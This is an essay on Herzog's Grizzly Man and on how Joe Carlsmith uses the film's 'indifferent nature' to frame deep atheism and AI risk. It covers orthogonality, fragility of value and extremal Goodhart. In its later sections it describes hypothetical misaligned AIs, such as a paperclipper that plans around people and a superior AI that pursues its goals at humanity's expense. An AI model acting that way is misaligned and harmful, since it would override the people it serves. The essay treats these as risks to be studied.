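# Herzog's indifferent nature in Joe Carlsmith's account of deep atheism

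## Herzog, Treadwell and what Carlsmith takes from the film

*Grizzly Man* (2005) is a documentary by the German director Werner Herzog about Timothy Treadwell, an American who camped for thirteen summers among the brown bears of Katmai National Park in Alaska. In October 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend, Amie Huguenard. Treadwell loved the bears and told them so on camera. Herzog built the film largely from Treadwell's footage, but he saw in the bears "the overwhelming indifference of nature".

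In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith borrowed the phrase for a series of essays about artificial intelligence. He uses it to introduce deep atheism, his term for a fundamental mistrust of both Nature and bare intelligence. By bare intelligence he means the ability to predict and steer the world, apart from any particular goals. Carlsmith thinks this mistrust lies behind much of the worry about AI, especially the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's. He is quite sympathetic to it but does not accept all of it, and he also has reservations about Herzog's picture of the bears.

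### Treadwell at Katmai

Treadwell came to Alaska from Malibu, California, with no training as a naturalist. According to The Seattle Times' *'Bear whisperer' loses life to creature he loved* (2003), he barely got through his first summer, unable to pitch a tent, stay dry or cook, and with a sleeping bag several sizes too small. He kept going back, gave the bears names, talked to them and sometimes touched them. During his last five seasons he shot more than a hundred hours of video. He believed the bears needed his protection, although they lived on federally protected land. Herzog, interviewed in August 2005 for the Los Angeles Times' *On Treadwell's turf*, suspected that it was Treadwell who needed the bears. Treadwell had been a heavy drinker and had nearly died of a heroin overdose, and Herzog thought the bears had probably redeemed him.

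Treadwell went without the usual precautions of an electric fence around his camp and bear spray. Carlsmith notes in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the first essay of the series, that Treadwell had used the spray once and felt such grief at the pain it seemed to cause the bear that he refused to use it again. The National Park Service's *Technical Board of Investigation* (2003), which reviewed his death, found that he had publicly acknowledged the risk and advised other people not to copy him. In one of his last videos, he described his campsite as potentially dangerous but said that he understood these bears and that they would not harm him.

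The time stamp on Treadwell's camera, which was running during the attack, shows that he died on 5 October 2003, though published accounts disagree about the date. A state trooper, Sergeant Maurice Hughes, read the time stamp off the tape and found that the camera's clock was three hours ahead of local time. After that correction, the recording runs from 1:47 to 1:53 in the afternoon. The state medical examiner's form gives 6 October, the day a pilot came to collect the couple and found the tents flattened and a bear on top of what looked like a human body. The literary scholar Jessica Lentz (2025) gives 3 October in *Competing Visions of Nature*.

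The tape has sound but no picture. Treadwell was outside the tents in heavy rain when the bear attacked, and he called to Huguenard to come out and help him. She urged him to play dead. The bear seems to have backed off for a couple of minutes and then returned, and she screamed at him to fight. She was still alive when the tape ran out. Her journal shows that she had been more or less afraid of the bears all along.

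Rangers shot a large male near the camp the next day, and Larry Van Daele, a state wildlife biologist, found human remains in its stomach. The bear was about 28 years old, with worn teeth and broken canines, but in reasonable condition. Van Daele suggested, while acknowledging that he was guessing, that the old bear needed more fat for the winter in a poor year for berries, came upon Treadwell while walking a bear trail that passed the tent, and killed him opportunistically. The board put most of the blame on the campsite, which stood in thick brush near spawning salmon, where several bear trails met. It also attributed Treadwell's habits to his belief that he had a special relationship with the area's bears.

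According to the National Park Service file, Katmai has the highest documented density of brown bears in the world, and people regularly watch them there from close by, without guns and without trouble. Before this case, there was no record of a bear killing anyone in the park.

### What Herzog saw in the footage

Treadwell thought of the bears as friends, and he repeatedly tells the camera, "I would die for these animals." But in the film's opening scene he also warns that they will kill him if he shows weakness, and he vows to die for them but not at their claws. He was confident because he believed he had earned a relationship with them.

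Herzog's answer comes in two pieces of narration about 25 minutes apart, and Lentz transcribes both with their running times. The first follows Treadwell's distress over a dead fox. Herzog remarks that Treadwell seemed to ignore that there are predators in nature, then states his own belief that "the common denominator of the universe is not harmony, but chaos, hostility, and murder." The second comes near the end of the film, over a close-up of a bear. Herzog says of the faces of all the bears Treadwell filmed, "I discover no kinship, no understanding ..." He sees only the indifference of nature, and in the bear's blank stare "a half-bored interest in food".

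Printed versions of the second passage differ slightly. Lentz and The Dissolve's *The human nature of Werner Herzog's Grizzly Man* both quote Herzog as denying that there is any "such thing as a secret world of the bears". Reverse Shot's *The Beast Within* has "not such a thing as the secret world", and Carlsmith shortens the line to "no secret world". These variants don't change the meaning, and the words about overwhelming indifference are the same in all four. A larger difference is that Carlsmith's quotation stops one sentence early. Herzog goes on to say that for Treadwell this bear was a friend and a saviour, so the spoken passage ends with Treadwell's view of the bear rather than Herzog's.

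The two remarks make different claims, since something can be indifferent to people without being hostile to them. Herzog combined them when the Los Angeles Times asked him to elaborate on indifference. His answer showed that he did not only have bears in mind. He talked about the night sky, the chaos and hostility out there and the violent birth of stars, and concluded that Mother Nature is "utterly indifferent to human beings".

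Herzog didn't hold anything against bears, either. In the same interview, he pointed out that grizzlies graze like cattle and sleep half the year, that bee stings kill far more people than bears do, and that nobody should demonize the animal. He advised people to respect bears and stay away from them, whereas Treadwell had loved them and come close. Herzog could not stand the sentimental idea of nature as a harmony, which he blamed on New Age thinking and Disney in The Austin Chronicle's *Discord and Ecstasy* (2005). He also described the film there as a running argument with Treadwell, like those he has with brothers he loves.

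### Is the film fair to Treadwell and to the bears?

The film scholar Benjamin Noys (2010), in *Antiphusis*, finds less brotherly love in the film. He describes it as a contest between two filmmakers, one living and one dead, over what nature is. He calls the contest uneven because viewers see Treadwell's point of view only through the statements Herzog chose to put on screen. Herzog had defended the obsessive heroes of his earlier films as one family of solitary rebels, but Noys thinks he appears to lack that sympathy for Treadwell.

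Lentz comes to the friendlier conclusion that the editing sets clashing views side by side without ranking them. Her best example is a cut between two interviews. Sam Egli, who helped to recover the remains, thinks Treadwell had lost sight of what was really going on. The ecologist Marnie Gaede, a friend of Treadwell's, then describes his wish to become like a bear as almost religious. After this, Herzog defends Treadwell as a filmmaker who improvised shots that no studio crew could have got.

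Lentz's description suits much of the film, but it fits the ending badly. She grants that Herzog's voice-over drives the narrative and that the lines about indifference act almost as his conclusion. Treadwell gets plenty of screen time but no chance to reply. Noys is more convincing on that point, even if Herzog's affection for Treadwell was real.

There is less evidence on whether Herzog is fair to the bears. Lentz says Herzog's view that they lack emotion is a matter of personal interpretation, and Herzog's narration presents it that way, with phrases like "I discover", "I see" and "to me". Herzog bases his argument on the bears' faces on film. A viewer who sees no emotion in a bear's face may be right about the bear, or may see none only because people read bears poorly. Treadwell, who saw friendship there, may also have misread the bears, though he had spent thirteen summers in their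 company.

Herzog interviews Sven Haakanson, a curator at the Alutiiq Museum in Kodiak and a member of the Alutiiq, a Native people who have long lived alongside these bears. Haakanson says Treadwell "crossed a boundary that we lived with for 7000 years". Where he grew up, people and bears avoid each other, and he considers acting like a bear on the bears' own ground the worst disrespect. He also says Treadwell may have done the bears more damage than good, because bears that get used to one harmless man will assume all humans are safe.

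Haakanson's boundary sounds like Herzog's. Early in the film Herzog says that Treadwell "crossed an invisible borderline", and Lentz thinks the interview lends that claim legitimacy. But they agree only about how people should act around bears. In *The cosmopolitics of Herzog's bears*, the filmmaker Finn Yarbrough (2015) examines Alutiiq tradition and finds that it separates people from bears much less sharply than the film suggests. He quotes the Alutiiq scholar Alisha Drabek, who describes the relationship between humans and animals as familial, with stories in which people turn into bears. He also quotes an elder, Phyllis Peterson, whose grandfather told her that bears were once people who had run away, and that they understand when someone talks to them.

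Yarbrough's suggestion that Treadwell had unknowingly wandered into an Alutiiq shapeshifting story is best taken as a literary conceit. The traditions he quotes are still awkward for Herzog, because they give a reason to keep away from bears that doesn't depend on the bears being blank. People keep their distance out of respect for the bear as a someone, somewhat as they would with a powerful neighbour. Haakanson can therefore agree with Herzog's judgment of what Treadwell did without agreeing that the bears were blank.

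### Carlsmith and his series

When Carlsmith wrote about the film, he was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, and held a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. In November 2025 he announced, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, that he was joining Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to help design the model's character and the constitution that describes it. In a March 2026 talk at Yale Law School, he said he had helped write that constitution.

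The series began in January 2024 under the title *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. It is about how agents with different values should relate to one another, and the ethics of seeking and sharing power. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do roughly everything a human mind can do. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones people meant it to have. The fear is that a misaligned AI more capable than humans would achieve its goals at their expense, perhaps killing them.

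Yudkowsky has warned of this for more than two decades. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his essays did much to create the "rationalist" community, an online movement devoted to clearer reasoning, where much of the debate about AI risk developed. Many people who worry about AI disagree with him about how likely disaster is, or why. Carlsmith treats him as the paradigm of a deep atheist, so the series' claims about deep atheism are often about Yudkowsky in particular.

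### One film, two uses

*Gentleness and the artificial Other* opens with the argument that AGIs would be scary because they would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans. Carlsmith calls this the "second species" argument and admits that its logic is far from airtight. He is more bothered by how much it leaves out, because a new kind of mind is also something to be curious about. He offers the documentary *My Octopus Teacher* as a model of a better meeting. In the film, a diver named Craig Foster visits a wild octopus every day until she reaches out a tentacle and touches his hand.

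Treadwell is the hard case for this ideal. Like Foster, he wanted an encounter and went about it with affection, but Foster had little to fear from an octopus. Carlsmith thinks that bears really are fellow creatures and that Treadwell was right to look for one. Egli mocked Treadwell for expecting to bond with the bears as "children of the universe", but Carlsmith partly defends the idea, since he feels that merely sharing a world with another being is enough for a seed of sympathy. He worries that the sympathy may run in one direction only, and that someone who approaches another being with care and reverence can still get eaten.

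Herzog need not be right about bears for this purpose. An animal with a rich inner life could also have killed Treadwell, and Van Daele's account of the attack is compatible with either view of bears. The case is weaker as a test of gentleness. Carlsmith allows that Treadwell's approach was sometimes clumsy, but Haakanson makes the stronger objection that a person who truly respected the bears would have kept away from them. By that standard, Treadwell failed at the very thing Carlsmith credits him for. The warning still holds, since good intentions did not protect Treadwell, though it may apply more to closeness than to care.

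Carlsmith uses the film differently in the second essay, *Deep atheism and AI risk*. He begins by briefly recalling Treadwell's death, then turns to Herzog's verdict, now with "Nature" capitalized. He suggests that the strand of the AI debate descended from Yudkowsky has a similar outlook, but he doesn't claim that anyone got the idea from Herzog. "Nature" in this essay means the whole uncontrolled reality that produced human beings, which Carlsmith also calls "the Real", rather than Alaska or its animals.

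Carlsmith introduces the idea by writing that Herzog accuses Treadwell of failing to take nature's indifference seriously. This combines two moments in the film. Herzog explicitly criticizes Treadwell for ignoring predators when he discusses the fox, and he separately describes the indifference he sees in the bears' faces. Herzog would be unlikely to object to the combination, given his remarks about the night sky. But one man's impression that a bear's stare was blank is weak evidence for a view of reality as a whole, and the reasons for holding such a view have to come from outside the film.

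## From an indifferent Nature to deep atheism

Carlsmith reconstructs Yudkowsky's mistrust of Nature from three ingredients, though not as a formal proof. The first is shallow atheism, his name for disbelief only in an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good God. The second is "scout mindset", the wish to see things as they are rather than as one would like them to be. The third is some rules of thumb about how likely a claim is before anyone has looked at the evidence. The mistrust of bare intelligence needs a further argument about whether smarter minds come to agree on what is good.

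### Other things to stop trusting

Carlsmith considers shallow atheism the easy part, and he thinks the suffering of wild animals supports it more simply than the suffering of children does. He mentions parasitic wasps, whose larvae eat living caterpillars from the inside, and old elephants that starve when their last teeth fall out. Believers often explain evil by human freedom, but humans didn't cause the forest fires that burned deer alive millions of years ago. As Carlsmith understands them, the theologian David Bentley Hart and the writer C. S. Lewis attribute such suffering to demons, who, like humans, were free and fell.

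A person can reject all of that and still have great faith in parents, teachers, science, tradition or a community of like-minded people. Carlsmith calls these "gods" in an extended sense, and a deep atheist stops taking them on trust too. Yudkowsky, whose parents were Orthodox Jews, has said that rejecting their religion broke his trust in the sanity of the people around him. He thinks nobody starts growing as a rationalist until that trust breaks. Carlsmith is doubtful, because whether parents or institutions deserve trust seems to him a question of fact on which careful people could disagree.

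Carlsmith borrows the Chinese terms yin and yang to describe what follows from this loss. He uses yin to mean receiving and letting go, and yang to mean acting and controlling. Someone who believes that a good God looks after the world can safely be yin much of the time, but has more reason to take charge if they come to believe that nobody is looking after it.

### What scout mindset rules out

People with scout mindset can't dismiss a possibility just because it would be too horrible. Before they look, they have to allow that reality could be as bad as their evidence permits. Carlsmith thinks any honest way of forming beliefs requires this. It means they can't be so trusting that they are sure in advance that all will be well.

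That isn't enough for deep atheism, since a possible danger may be very unlikely. Carlsmith cites the writer Kaj Sotala, who points out that vigilance uses resources, so the bare possibility of harm can't justify it. A scout might look around and find that her parents are sane, her civilization is competent and she is in little danger. Even if her parents sometimes make mistakes, she gains by checking their answers only if she can expect to improve on them. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky mixes up the general rule about honesty with particular verdicts about what deserves trust, and often accuses people of breaking the rule when they disagree with the verdicts.

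### One suspect in a million

The rules of thumb about probability are meant to explain why a scout would start out expecting little from Nature. If a perfect God had made everything, everything would be good in some way, even if nobody could see how. Without such a God, some part of reality may still be good, but its existence is no longer a reason to think so. Anyone who says it is good needs evidence, as they would for any other specific claim.

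Rationalists call it "privileging the hypothesis" when someone takes a specific claim seriously without enough evidence to single it out from the alternatives. Carlsmith illustrates the mistake with a murder that any of a million people might have committed. Before there is any evidence, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being guilty. A detective who begins by wondering whether a man called Mortimer did it has skipped most of the investigation, which is narrowing the million suspects down to a few.

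Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, shows how much work that is:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if he is guilty ÷ chance of it if he is innocent)

The odds of Mortimer's guilt start at 1 to 999,999. Suppose a witness gives a description that is sure to fit the murderer and fits one innocent person in a thousand, and Mortimer fits it. The odds rise a thousandfold, but only to about 1 to 1,000, because roughly a thousand innocent people also fit the description. To reach even odds, the detective needs evidence about a million times more likely if Mortimer is guilty than if he is innocent. A second, independent clue as strong as the first would bring the combined evidence to that level. To be 99% sure, the detective needs evidence about 99 million times more likely if Mortimer is guilty than if he is innocent.

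The step from murder to goodness is much weaker. "Mortimer is innocent" is also a hypothesis, and the same is true of nearly every suspect, so the rule can't simply be that most hypotheses are false. Carlsmith rephrases it to say that most claims that things are some *particular* way are false. He admits that this is imprecise, and that "particular" may just mean "unlikely beforehand", which would make the rule trivial. This gap is serious because the murder example relies on the million suspects being equally likely, and nobody knows how to divide all the ways a world could be into equally likely possibilities.

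### The box of sand

Carlsmith's second example shows how much a person's expectations depend on their values. Someone shakes a box of sand and guesses, before looking, whether the result is good. The answer is almost certainly no if only a sandcastle counts as good, and almost certainly yes if anything except a sandcastle does. People who think goodness is just the absence of suffering should also expect a good result, since most arrangements of sand don't suffer. Carlsmith remarks that an ethics focused on suffering is in this sense the optimistic one, at least before its followers observe the actual world. Yudkowsky is closer to the person who wants a sandcastle, because he thinks almost everything of value depends on getting many details right.

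In a lecture at Stanford University in October 2024, Carlsmith illustrated the same idea with the room he was speaking in. He asked the students to imagine every possible arrangement of the matter in it, ranked as good, bad or neutral. A few arrangements would contain happy people and a few people in pain, but the vast majority would be random stuff with neither.

Both examples assume that the world is something like a random draw, but much of it isn't. Gravity gathers matter into stars, and evolution builds animals that can feel pain and pleasure. Carlsmith makes a related point in the essay about where goodness comes from. Nature gave people "hearts" that respond to things in their surroundings, such as friendship and love, so it is no coincidence that those surroundings contain some of what they value. The example of shaking a box of sand leaves out the fact that the same process produced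 both people's values and the world around them.

### Indifferent or hostile?

By this argument, active badness is as unlikely as goodness. Torture also requires a very particular arrangement: a creature that can suffer and something that keeps hurting it. Carlsmith therefore concludes that an unexamined part of reality is probably neither good nor bad. This supports Herzog's remark about indifference but not his other remark, that the universe runs on hostility and murder.

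Yudkowsky also distinguishes an indifferent universe from an evil one. After his brother Yehuda died at nineteen, Yudkowsky wrote that he would call such a death evil if any mind had permitted it, but that he did not believe the universe to be evil. He was still furious at the way things are.

In *Notes on deep atheism* (2025), the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen distinguishes less strictly between hostility and indifference, describing deep atheism as the view that reality is "hostile or indifferent" to human flourishing. A person could reasonably fear either, but the two claims require different evidence. A hostile universe should produce more suffering than chance and blind processes would, and the argument from the sand gives no reason to expect that.

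An indifferent Nature is not much safer than a hostile one, and Carlsmith notes that indifference can easily be its own kind of bad. If the box holds a sandcastle, almost any shake will ruin it, though nothing in the box is opposed to sandcastles. Nature can similarly harm people with something to lose without being opposed to them.

### How much weight the argument bears

Carlsmith calls all this far from rigorous, and in the lecture he described it as a hazy intuition. He also expects evidence to outweigh it quickly. For example, most people aren't named Joe, but anyone he introduces himself to will immediately stop relying on that statistic. Likewise, most arrangements of atoms aren't a car, but he can point to his car.

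Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky also relies on a suspicion that people's optimistic beliefs tend to come from wishful thinking rather than evidence. If they do, the fact that many people trust in progress or in their government should not reassure us much. But this claim about human psychology needs evidence of its own, and it doesn't count against the view of an optimist who has good evidence.

In the closing essay of the series, Carlsmith agrees with deep atheists about death, suffering and the brutality of Nature, and thinks these are enough to break some kinds of trust in the universe. He would rather decide case by case which kinds of trust these break, and in which situations. Overall, he is "quite sympathetic" to the deep atheist's view of how far Nature can be trusted.

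The Stanford lecture defines deep atheism more simply, as the combination of naturalism, the claim that no perfect being or goodness underlies reality, and moral anti-realism, the claim that there are no moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. Moral anti-realism matters to Carlsmith because he takes it to mean that intelligent agents don't come to share the same values as they get smarter. The argument about arrangements of matter appears only afterwards, as an extra reason to want control. But naturalism by itself only takes away a guarantee that things are good. A person still needs the argument about arrangements of matter, or some evidence, to expect that things mostly won't be good.

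Carlsmith mentions another reason for mistrust, which he says he might add to his definition of deep atheism. Unchecked competition tends to favour power, because whoever is willing to give up some goodness for more power is more likely to win. He counts evolution as a partial example. This is a better reason to be wary of the living world than the shaken box of sand, because evolution, unlike shaking, pushes in a direction.

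### Dead cubs and flour beetles

Carlsmith's examples of cruelty repeatedly involve killing the young. He recalls a dead bear cub with a severed arm in *Grizzly Man*. Herzog supposes that a male bear tore the arm off to stop a female from lactating. This makes sense if a female who stops nursing can mate again sooner, giving the male a chance to father her next cubs. If Herzog is right, the male has nothing against the cub, which is merely in his way, and the scene illustrates indifference better than murder. But one cub and a guess about how it died is little evidence of how often bears do this or why.

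Yudkowsky's own example is an experiment. He was mocking some biologists' old hope that predators would evolve to limit their breeding so as not to run out of prey. They expected this from group selection, in which groups that do well leave more descendants than groups that do badly. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles by controlling which groups could reproduce, favouring large groups in one set of populations and small groups in another. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, a later paper on artificial selection, reports that after nine rounds the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

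According to Yudkowsky, the adult beetles in the small groups had "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae" rather than learned restraint. Carlsmith looked for this result and couldn't find it. In the table he consulted, adults from the small groups ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the control beetles, and at about the same rates as adults from the large groups. He found nothing specific to female larvae.

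One reader of the essay replied that the table gives averages over all the populations in each set, and that Wade explains in the text why those averages mislead. On average, the populations selected for smallness did at least as well as the controls on every measured trait that should raise their numbers, but they had far fewer adults. Wade called the result unexpected and looked at the populations one by one. They differed significantly from each other on five of the nine traits. Some had more cannibalism than the controls, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs.

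Yudkowsky was therefore right that selection for small groups sometimes produced more cannibalism, but wrong to present this as the beetles' general response. The detail about female larvae appears to be a mistake. The paper recorded the sex ratio among pupae that had survived the adults. If the adults in some populations had singled out females, that ratio should have varied between populations, and it apparently did not.

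The corrected result fits Carlsmith's argument better than Yudkowsky's version did. Wade selected for low numbers, and the beetles reached them through cannibalism and also by laying fewer eggs, which is very close to the restraint that the hopeful biologists had predicted. An indifferent process would be expected to produce both, since it favors any available way of lowering the numbers, pleasant or not.

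Selection on groups has also made animals less brutal to each other. Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) describes experiments by William Muir of Purdue University, who bred hens from the cages that laid the most eggs instead of from the best individual layers. Deaths from aggressive pecking fell from 68% in the early generations to under 9% by the sixth, and egg production more than doubled. Selecting for eggs made the hens gentler because cages where hens killed each other produced fewer eggs.

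The hen example comes from a review Wade co-authored of 280 studies that document selection on more than one level at once. The reviewers acknowledge that studies finding no effect on groups probably went unpublished. The review is evidence against dismissing group selection altogether, but the beetle and hen experiments do not show that wild predators spare their prey, because scientists chose which groups would breed in both experiments.

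### Can anyone mistrust a universe?

One commenter on the essay objected that trust and distrust are social emotions, so feeling either towards nature means treating it as a person. On this view, deep atheism is closer to religion than shallow atheism is, because deep atheists still treat nature as a cosmic parent, though one they no longer trust. A deeper atheist would stop seeing minds where there are none, in governments and companies as well as in nature.

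In his closing essay, Carlsmith uses "trustworthy" to mean something like "can be counted on to end up good". In that sense, a hiker can mistrust the ice on a lake without supposing that the ice has intentions. On this definition, mistrust of Nature is a prediction that can be right or wrong, which answers the objection that we can only mistrust something that has intentions.

Some of Carlsmith's language still makes it easy to mistake indifference for hostility. He writes of orphans, of a terrible Mother who eats her babies, and of a Nature that looks back "dead-eyed". He uses these images partly to convey how the outlook feels, and they do that well. But a person who feels abandoned by a parent is likely to feel wronged, and nothing in a blank universe has wronged anyone.

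### Nielsen's optimistic cosmism

Nielsen has a simpler complaint about the name. People often tell him that deep atheism isn't about atheism at all. Someone could believe firmly in God and think God cruel or chaotic, or believe in a loving God and a hostile universe. Nielsen's example is C. S. Lewis, who wondered whether God might be evil after his wife died of cancer. Nielsen counts him as a deep atheist for a while, although Lewis never stopped believing in God. Albert Einstein, conversely, was close to being an atheist but had an extraordinary faith that the universe was orderly and knowable. The best alternative name Nielsen can think of is "cosmic pessimist", but he isn't quite happy with that either.

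The complaint is fair if atheism means only a belief about God. Under the Stanford definition, though, Lewis would not qualify, because he thought a God did underlie reality and feared what that God was like. Nielsen describes a mood that believers can share, while Carlsmith's definition also includes a claim about what exists.

Nielsen calls himself an optimistic cosmist. He agrees that the universe at large looks indifferent or even hostile, but he is struck by how much it allows. Small physical systems such as human beings can work out how their surroundings behave and improve them. Living things can repair and copy themselves. People have built pockets of safety with the help of immune systems, courts and armies, and several billion of them will learn to read and live past seventy. Universes that nothing inside them could understand or control are easy to imagine. Nielsen grants that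 nobody could exist in such a universe to wonder about it, but he still finds it remarkable that this one is friendly enough to have people in it.

Very little of this contradicts deep atheism. Nielsen's safe places exist because living things made and maintain them, and Yudkowsky would say something similar about where safety comes from. The two differ more on whether such places can last. Nielsen worries about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", roughly the idea that many civilizations will eventually invent something that destroys them. He considers belief in this hypothesis a form of deep atheism, and says that the prospect of artificial superintelligence is testing his optimism.

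### Is it an argument or a temperament?

Nielsen doubts that people usually reason their way to a view of the universe. A parent whose child dies of cancer may come to feel that the world is a much harsher place without revising the statistics on childhood mortality. He thinks such attitudes come from genes, culture, habit and experience, and often least of all from intellectual belief. He also thinks it would take a lot of work to turn deep atheism into a scientific question, because friendliness may be a parochial idea that matters to mammals but not to sharks.

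A reader who returned to the essay after two years was even more sceptical. The reader suggested that a good philosopher can write persuasively for either side but that the attitude probably doesn't rest on the arguments, and advised ordinary people against trying to adopt it as a creed.

This seems right as psychology, and Yudkowsky's account of losing his parents' faith supports it. But the attitude can still be assessed. A person may come to mistrust Nature through grief and still be correct that no one is in charge of it. The attitude also leads people to particular beliefs that can be checked, such as that beetles bred for small groups will eat their young. Yudkowsky told the beetle story to expose other people's wishful thinking, and he got part of it wrong in a way that suited his own view.

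## Why intelligence is expected to be indifferent too

Yudkowsky expects a smart enough machine to master the world, and he fears it partly because he doesn't trust intelligence to give it good goals. Carlsmith sums up the view as "Mind is just Nature, organized and amplified." If nothing in Nature cares what happens to people, a mind produced by natural processes need not care either, and more intelligence only makes it better at getting what it happens to want.

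The underlying claim, which philosophers and AI researchers call orthogonality, is that an agent's intelligence does not determine its values. An agent can use its intelligence to learn new facts, spot a bad argument or understand its own psychology, but on this view it can't reason its way to a goal without already valuing something. Someone who reasons their way out of wanting revenge does so for the sake of something else they already cared about, such as their family. The idea goes back at least to the philosopher David Hume, who called reason a slave of the passions.

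In Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide", humans meet an intelligent alien species that eats its own children, who are conscious and suffer. The aliens' word for "good" translates as "to eat children", and they kept the practice even once they could change it. The usual example in debates about AI is the paperclipper, an imagined powerful AI whose goal, such as making paperclips, is worthless to us. It could understand that people don't want to be turned into paperclips, but would use that knowledge only to plan around them.

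On this account, human intelligence serves friendship and love because evolution had already shaped people to care about them. An AI gets its goals from training, which is not guaranteed to make it care about the same things.

Orthogonality only means that a brilliant paperclipper is possible, though. How likely anyone is to build one depends on whether smart minds tend to discover what is good and act on it, and on how closely an AI's goals have to match ours.

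### Could a paperclipper reason its way to goodness?

Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, might hope that it could. Carlsmith mainly discusses realists who place these truths outside the natural world, and distinguishes two versions of their view.

In one version of moral realism, moral truth has no effect on anything in Nature, including brains. People guess at it from their intuitions, but those intuitions came from evolution, which moral truth didn't influence. This version doesn't imply that a paperclipper will or won't change its mind. It also leaves humans no better placed than the paperclipper, since neither has any reason to think it happened to end up with the true values.

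In the other version of moral realism, reason can reach moral truth, roughly as it reaches mathematical truth. Carlsmith thinks realists of this kind should expect aliens and AIs to agree with us about morality once everyone is smart enough. An AI that valued only paperclips would do some moral philosophy, discover that friendship matters and paperclips don't, and change its behaviour. Developers would hardly need to train AIs to behave well, because good behaviour would come with intelligence. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, and Carlsmith observes that few realists would bet on it.

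Many would take the middle position that an AI would learn what is good but might not be moved by it. People often believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. But a realist who accepts that an agent can know what is good without being moved by it makes nearly the same practical forecast as Yudkowsky, who also expects a powerful AI to know what humans mean by "good".

The reader who returned to Carlsmith's essay after two years thought Carlsmith had attacked a weak form of realism. In the form the reader preferred, moral claims have a status like mathematical ones. One can expect any advanced reasoner to use something equivalent to 1, 2, 3 without positing a separate realm of numbers, and perhaps reasoners also tend to reach some of the same moral conclusions. The reader did not think this solves AI risk.

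Both the objection and the concession seem right. Shared mathematics shows that independent minds can converge without any mysterious contact with another realm. But knowing mathematics doesn't give anyone a goal, and an AI that wants only to make paperclips can use the same arithmetic as a charity. Convergence on morality would protect people only if an AI acted on the shared conclusions even when it could gain by ignoring them.

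### Why a near miss might not be good enough

The worry also has to cover an AI whose values come out roughly right, since developers are not trying to build paperclippers. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, so a future optimized for slightly wrong values could lose almost everything of worth. If the values leave out boredom, one perfect experience might be repeated forever. If they leave out contact with reality, people might spend eternity in pleasant simulations. If they leave out consciousness, there could be a thriving civilization in which nobody experiences anything.

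These examples all remove a whole ingredient. The researcher Katja Grace questions the thesis in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, replying that one could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Small errors in learning may be much milder than the ones Yudkowsky imagines.

The more general argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith explains the extremal version in terms of an optimizer, a system that searches for whatever ranks highest by its goal and brings it about. Its goal may agree well with ours on the ordinary options where the two have been compared, but a powerful optimizer searches a much larger space, where the agreement may fail.

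An invented example shows the size of the effect. An AI ranks options by a score that stands in for their true value. It starts with 100 familiar options, on which the score is exactly right, so testers who check every one of them find nothing wrong. Then the AI becomes able to consider a million unfamiliar options too. The scores run just as high on these, but they have no relation to true value, and only one unfamiliar option in a thousand is any good. If the AI takes the option with the highest score, the chance that it takes a familiar one is

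100 ÷ 1,000,100 ≈ 1 in 10,000

The AI will almost certainly choose an unfamiliar option, and the high score is no evidence that the option is good. The chance of a good result is therefore about one in a thousand, no better than picking at random, even though there were a thousand good unfamiliar options to find. A weaker AI that could consider only 100 unfamiliar options would have had an even chance of choosing a familiar one. Because the score is equally faulty in both cases, the worse odds come from the wider search.

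This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that score and value are completely unrelated. Suppose instead that they have a correlation of 0.5 among the unfamiliar options, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, and that both follow a bell curve. The top-scoring option of the million then has more than a one-in-five chance of being in the top thousandth by value. That is still too low to rely on when the future is at stake, but it is over 200 times the chance when score and value are unrelated. Carlsmith says that defenders of fragility need to explain much more fully when and why the correlation breaks down.

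### The same argument applied to people

Nothing in that calculation is specific to machines, and Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't apply between humans too. Some of his friends, for example, would be content with a perfect experience on repeat, or with life in a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standards their ideal future is close to worthless, which makes them something like paperclippers relative to him. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who only want to end suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

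Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share the same track through the city and then run to opposite ends of the map. Nearly all moral systems approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, because people worked them out on the same everyday cases. Their agreement on those cases is weak evidence that they agree on unfamiliar ones. By the same argument, a person can even have reason to distrust their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might alter their values slightly.

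Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many people, if they controlled the future, would make it far better than one full of paperclips. One possible explanation is that human values converge when people reflect on them. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and deep atheists should be the first to suspect wishful thinking. A better-supported reply is that humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, and differ from AIs much more than from each other. But nobody has shown how much similarity is enough, so this reply doesn't yet establish that a human in control would be tolerable and an AI would not.

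Carlsmith concludes instead that the standard is extraordinarily high. To meet it, someone's values must be safe to impose on the whole universe without any check. People have never had to meet that standard to live together, because laws, rivals and shared norms keep any one of them from gaining absolute power. AI risk is therefore partly a problem about the balance of power. The AIs' values still matter, since a world divided among several AIs with different worthless goals might have no room for people.

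A commenter on the essay argues that if powerful newcomers with different values always made things worse for everyone else, each person should be worse off in a world of 8 billion people than in a world of 800 million. The commenter doubts that this is so, which is a good reason not to treat every difference in values as a threat. As the commenter admits, the argument applies less to newcomers who are warlike or who band together against humans.

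### The 2025 book and Carlsmith's reply

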